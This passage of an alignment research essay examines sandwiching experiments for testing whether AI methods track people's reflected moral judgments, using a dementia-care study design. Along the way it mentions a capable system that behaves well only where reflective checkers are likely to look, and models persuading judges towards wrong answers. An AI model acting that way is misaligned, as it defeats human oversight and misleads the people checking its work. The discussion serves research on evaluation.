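Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, raised a related worry in a 2021 comment on a draft of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. He expected researchers trying to make a model useful for a particular task to spend most of their effort on engineering specific to that task, and he preferred that they work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that their techniques should be general. She also thought a programme to make models honest would drift towards errors people can easily spot for themselves.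 Hubinger found this last point persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted engineering. In the dementia study, developers could spend months teaching the model which considerations change people's minds about the four proposals. R would then rise on those proposals but not on any others.

### Reflection beyond the tested tiers

With three tiers, researchers can also test whether a method works across a wider gap than its developers worked with. The developers see only the one-minute and 20-minute answers. For the prediction version, they adjust the model's instructions until it forecasts the 20-minute answers well. For the assistance version, they adjust a five-minute conversation with the model until it brings participants' answers close to the 20-minute answers. They then freeze the method. The model forecasts the ten-hour answers, or new participants talk with it for 20 minutes. Other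 researchers compare the results with the actual ten-hour answers.

The forecasts have to beat the simple assumption that the shift between one minute and 20 minutes will happen again by the same amount. The averages in this table are invented to show how that assumption could fail.

| Proposal | One minute | 20 minutes | Ten hours | Forecast from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve meat to the former vegetarian | 40 | 46 | 55 | 52 |
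| Allow the new relationship | 35 | 42 | 52 | 49 |
| Withhold antibiotics | 60 | 66 | 48 | 72 |
| Say that the husband is out | 50 | 56 | 64 | 62 |

The rule's predictions are within three points on three proposals, so a model that did equally well on them would show little. On antibiotics, the rule is off by 24 points. Perhaps people first read about the right to refuse treatment and only later heard nurses describe residents who seemed to enjoy their lives. A model that predicted this reversal would have captured something about the content of longer reflection. Such reversals do occur, as in the South African sanitation scheme once real payments were offered.

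Evidence from other tasks suggests that methods work less well the further they are applied from the conditions their developers used. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, trained language models on some levels and tested them on others. Performance fell as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. This is a reason to measure R at each distance instead of assuming it stays constant, although difficulty on a benchmark is not the same as reflection.

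A conversation that helps people today might mislead them when a more capable and persuasive model conducts it. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Human or AI judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell.

No experiment can directly test whether a method would track reflection over decades. The three-tier test covers a factor of 30, from 20 minutes to ten hours. Fifty years of full-time thought is about 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times as long as the top tier. Reaching that would take nearly three more thirtyfold increases, and we have no reason to think that each one changes people's views in a similar way. As some philosophers argue, there may be no single answer to track, because equally good processes of reflection could lead to different answers.

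In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra expects only that successful techniques will keep working as models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The equivalent for reflection would be going from ten hours to perhaps twenty.

Yudkowsky, who also commented on the draft, wanted researchers who extend such results to list the conditions that held in their experiment and might not hold later. The model may have been unable to represent human psychology in detail, it may have searched only weakly for answers that people would accept, and the AI system had not yet changed the world in which the experiment took place. All three conditions matter for value extrapolation. By 2060, someone may have spent decades talking with AI systems, and her reflection may be unlike anything a study in 2026 could observe. Yudkowsky was still more positive about the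 proposal than Cotra had expected, and with his approval she described his position as "cautious relative optimism".

A reader of the published post was pessimistic about sandwiching for moral questions. Suppose the laypeople in a study oppose abortion, the experts support it, and a method successfully moves the laypeople's judgments to match the experts'. If researchers then apply the method to the experts, the result may be support for legalising infanticide. The reader asked whether the experts would be allowed to reject this result or would have to accept it as better performance. The experts could check surprising medical advice by seeing whether patients recovered, but on moral questions, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, they could not tell a mistake from an insight they were not ready for.

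Another reader replied that disputes of this kind matter little for safety, because an AI system that struggles with abortion must already have learned countless obvious things, such as that nobody wants a room flooded in order to fill a cauldron. If this is right, even a very successful experiment would not test the value judgments on which safety most depends. Brief and long reflectors agree about flooding the room, so there is no gap between their judgments for a model to close.

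### Other explanations for a match

The model may succeed because it has read what reflective people usually conclude. Bioethicists have argued for decades about whether a person's wishes before dementia should bind her carers afterwards, and a model can repeat their conclusions without being able to work out what people would think about other questions. Keeping the top tier's answers secret doesn't rule this out, because the same answers may already be common in the literature.

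Where the model got its answers may not matter to a care home that wants advice on familiar questions, but it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because nobody has written down what people conclude after reflecting for fifty years. Researchers could include questions that few people have written about, such as whether staff should correct a resident who now believes that she belongs to a different religion. If R is 70% on the familiar questions and 20% on the obscure ones, most of the success came from text the model was trained on.

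Participants may also have deferred to the model, as many people do when a chatbot recommends a moral choice without giving reasons. Telling the model to recommend nothing reduces this risk, but the model could still favour one side in its choice of arguments. To test for this, a small extra group could talk to a model told to favour the answers that the top tier moved away from. If this group moves 6 points towards those answers while the main group moves 7 points away from them, participants are mostly following the model. If the extra group moves only 1 point, they are judging the arguments for themselves. The researchers would have to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

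The reader who played down moral disputes worried more broadly that if researchers judge a project only by human feedback, they will select for answers that look good to people, whether or not they are good. The reader thought sandwiching addressed this problem, because experts can catch answers that fool laypeople, but gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve it across many domains without a major conceptual advance. After all, lawyers and clients have had a similar problem for centuries. A lawyer who doesn't know what a business owner wants, working with an owner who doesn't know the law, usually writes a worse contract than an owner who knows both. Cotra thought researchers had not yet tried hard enough to know how difficult the problem was. Someone else suggested letting the owner study law for a year, which is roughly what the top tier does for questions of value.

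Yudkowsky saw the same strength in the design, but warned that the check fails if researchers use it too often or the system is too capable. Suppose a team compares 20 useless versions of its method with the top tier on one question and keeps the best. If each estimate of R has an independent margin of error of 25 percentage points, the best version will appear to recover about 24% of the gap by luck. A capable system might also realise that more reflective people will check its work, and behave well only where they are likely to look. Cotra replied that her reason for emphasising people who are harder to fool was that they make the problem concrete and progress easy to recognise.

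### Shallow cues and sound reasons

A model can match reflective people's judgments by relying on something that merely accompanies their reasons. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by linking a value to a superficial feature and then separating the two. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally, so either the value or the style could explain every choice. The model then has to predict whether the user would prefer an agent that avoids harm but writes informally or one that promotes justice but writes formally.

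| Instructions to the model | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
| Reason step by step first | 25% |
| Go by the underlying value | 33% |
| Guessing at random | 50% |

All nine models followed the value less often than random guessing would. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones, and 40 examples helped no more than five did. Step-by-step reasoning may have lowered the rate because the models' explanations often mentioned the superficial features. The rate also varied with the value the user preferred: it was below average for keeping promises and reached 51% for tradition.

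The test is deliberately extreme in linking values and styles perfectly, which seldom happens in real life. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value is not always right, since someone who has chosen the formal agent 40 times may simply like formality. They suggest that the rate is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute score. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so they seem to have difficulty inferring a value from someone's choices. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and current models may do better.

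In the dementia study, the misleading cue might be moderation. If the ten-hour answers to every development question are closer to the middle of the scale than the one-minute answers, a method can score well just by making people more moderate. Researchers could guard against this by scoring the method on questions where the pilot suggests that reflection makes people's views more extreme.

Even a model that uses no such cue may reach the right verdicts through poor reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as experts' judgments. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have several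 reasonable answers, so a model that departs from the reference may not be wrong.

They also found that nearly all the studies used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one study gave models raw information to sort through, and only three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed more information.

A sandwiching experiment has the same weaknesses. R measures agreement with a reference standard. The proposal about antibiotics also already mentions that the resident seems content and wrote her request before her illness, and a model that discusses these facts well might overlook them in 40 pages of care notes. Researchers could give the model such notes, ask which facts matter, and compare its list with one from the top tier. They could also change a fact, such as by adding that she wrote the request a week after her husband died. If the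 model's help reflects an understanding of the reasons, the assisted tier's answers should shift about as much as those of a new group of long reflectors.

### Errors that both tiers share

A match can also come from a mistake shared by the assisted and top tiers. Suppose both briefings wrongly state that people with advanced dementia get over any distress within minutes. Long reflectors may then conclude that there is little harm in telling a widow with dementia that her husband has died, and a model that has learned the same mistake may lead brief reflectors to agree. R could then be 100%, and the noise ceiling would not reveal the mistake, because both top-tier groups would have made it.

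Moral blind spots are harder to find than factual mistakes. A deliberation among Americans in 1800 would very probably have ended with most participants still opposed to interracial marriage, and a model trained only on their books and newspapers could have predicted this. Today's participants and models also learn from much the same culture. Snoswell and colleagues note that almost all the theoretical frameworks in the studies they surveyed come from Western philosophy and psychology. Top tiers in several countries would reveal errors specific to one country, but not errors that everyone makes.

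### Simulated citizens' panels

One proposal would depend heavily on a method's success with new questions. In March 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to describe a way to build towards coherent extrapolated volition with language models. He was concerned with decisions that affect all users of an AI system, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. Companies were mostly making these decisions themselves. A representative panel of citizens could make them instead, but it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and developers may need answers to millions of questions.

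Leike proposed four steps:

- Collect questions about values, beginning with those that chatbots already face.
- Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of AI assistants, and record what they say and decide.
- Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about the experiences that shaped that person's views.
- Have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on a new question, and combine their conclusions by compromise or voting.

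A user who objected to a chatbot's answer could press a button to start such a deliberation within minutes. If the simulated panel disagreed with the chatbot, a person could review the case.

Leike considered three ways to measure whether the imitation works. The first is the model's error in predicting participants' exact words, which would reveal little about their values. The second is to have participants rate how well the model represents them. The third, and the closest to what matters, is whether simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones. This third measure is the prediction version of sandwiching, applied to groups. It is the most expensive of the three, and Leike thought researchers would have to keep repeating it to keep the simulations accurate. Earlier attempts to simulate deliberative polls did badly on this measure, but they gave general-purpose models a description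 of each participant instead of training the models on recorded deliberations.

Researchers can check a simulated panel against a real one only when real people with the same backgrounds can deliberate on the same question. Leike counts it as an advantage that simulated panels could include people whom no recruiter could find, but nobody could check those simulations this way.

The basic proposal represents people's present values and does not try to predict decades of reflection, despite its reference to extrapolated volition. When those values change, developers record new deliberations and retrain the model, so the system's moral progress is no faster than humanity's. Leike considers this a drawback, and in the longer run he would like to make the simulated participants more intelligent without changing their values. But he notes that people's values tend to change as they become better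 educated and think more critically. A developer would therefore need to know which changes the real person would have gone through herself, which would require the method to work across much wider gaps. Leike also warns against relying too heavily on simulated panels for important decisions.

### What a failure would show

If R is close to zero, the researchers should first check that there was a gap to recover. With the 8-point gap that the study requires, an estimate of 10% makes a true value above 35% unlikely. With a gap of only 3 points, the same estimate is compatible with a method that recovers three-quarters of the gap.

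Researchers should also check that the top tier's judgments were sound. If those judgments depended on which participants were grouped together, the assisted tier had no stable target. If long discussion made people's judgments worse, the assisted participants were right not to reach the same conclusions as the top tier.

Once the gap and the top tier have passed these checks, the model's forecasts help to locate the problem.

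| | Assisted answers reach the top tier's | Assisted answers stay near the brief tier's |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's forecasts are accurate** | The method may work, or people may be deferring | The model has the information, but people didn't get it from the conversation or rejected it |
| **Model's forecasts are poor** | The conversation helped people work out answers that the model could not predict | The model lacks the information, or the prompt failed to draw it out |

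If the forecasts are accurate but participants don't change their minds, the researchers can ask them why, or give some of them two hours instead of 20 minutes. Perhaps the people who reflected longer changed their minds because someone in their group described caring for her husband, and a model's summary of the same points didn't have that effect. The researchers could test this by showing a recording of her account to another group. If the forecasts are poor, a better prompt or a newer model might still succeed, so the failure is stronger evidence against that model and prompt than against value extrapolation in general.

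Failure in a well-run study should lower our confidence in longer extrapolations by more than success should raise it. If a method cannot predict the results of ten hours of reflection, it has given us no reason to trust its predictions about fifty years, but even a method that succeeds at ten hours may fail at any point after that. The main objection is that distant outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. A chess player may be sure that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to guess the grandmaster's next move. Similarly, people's views might change unpredictably for days and then settle somewhere that a model could predict. Supporters of a method who believe this should say before the study which questions they expect to follow this pattern and how long the views will take to settle.
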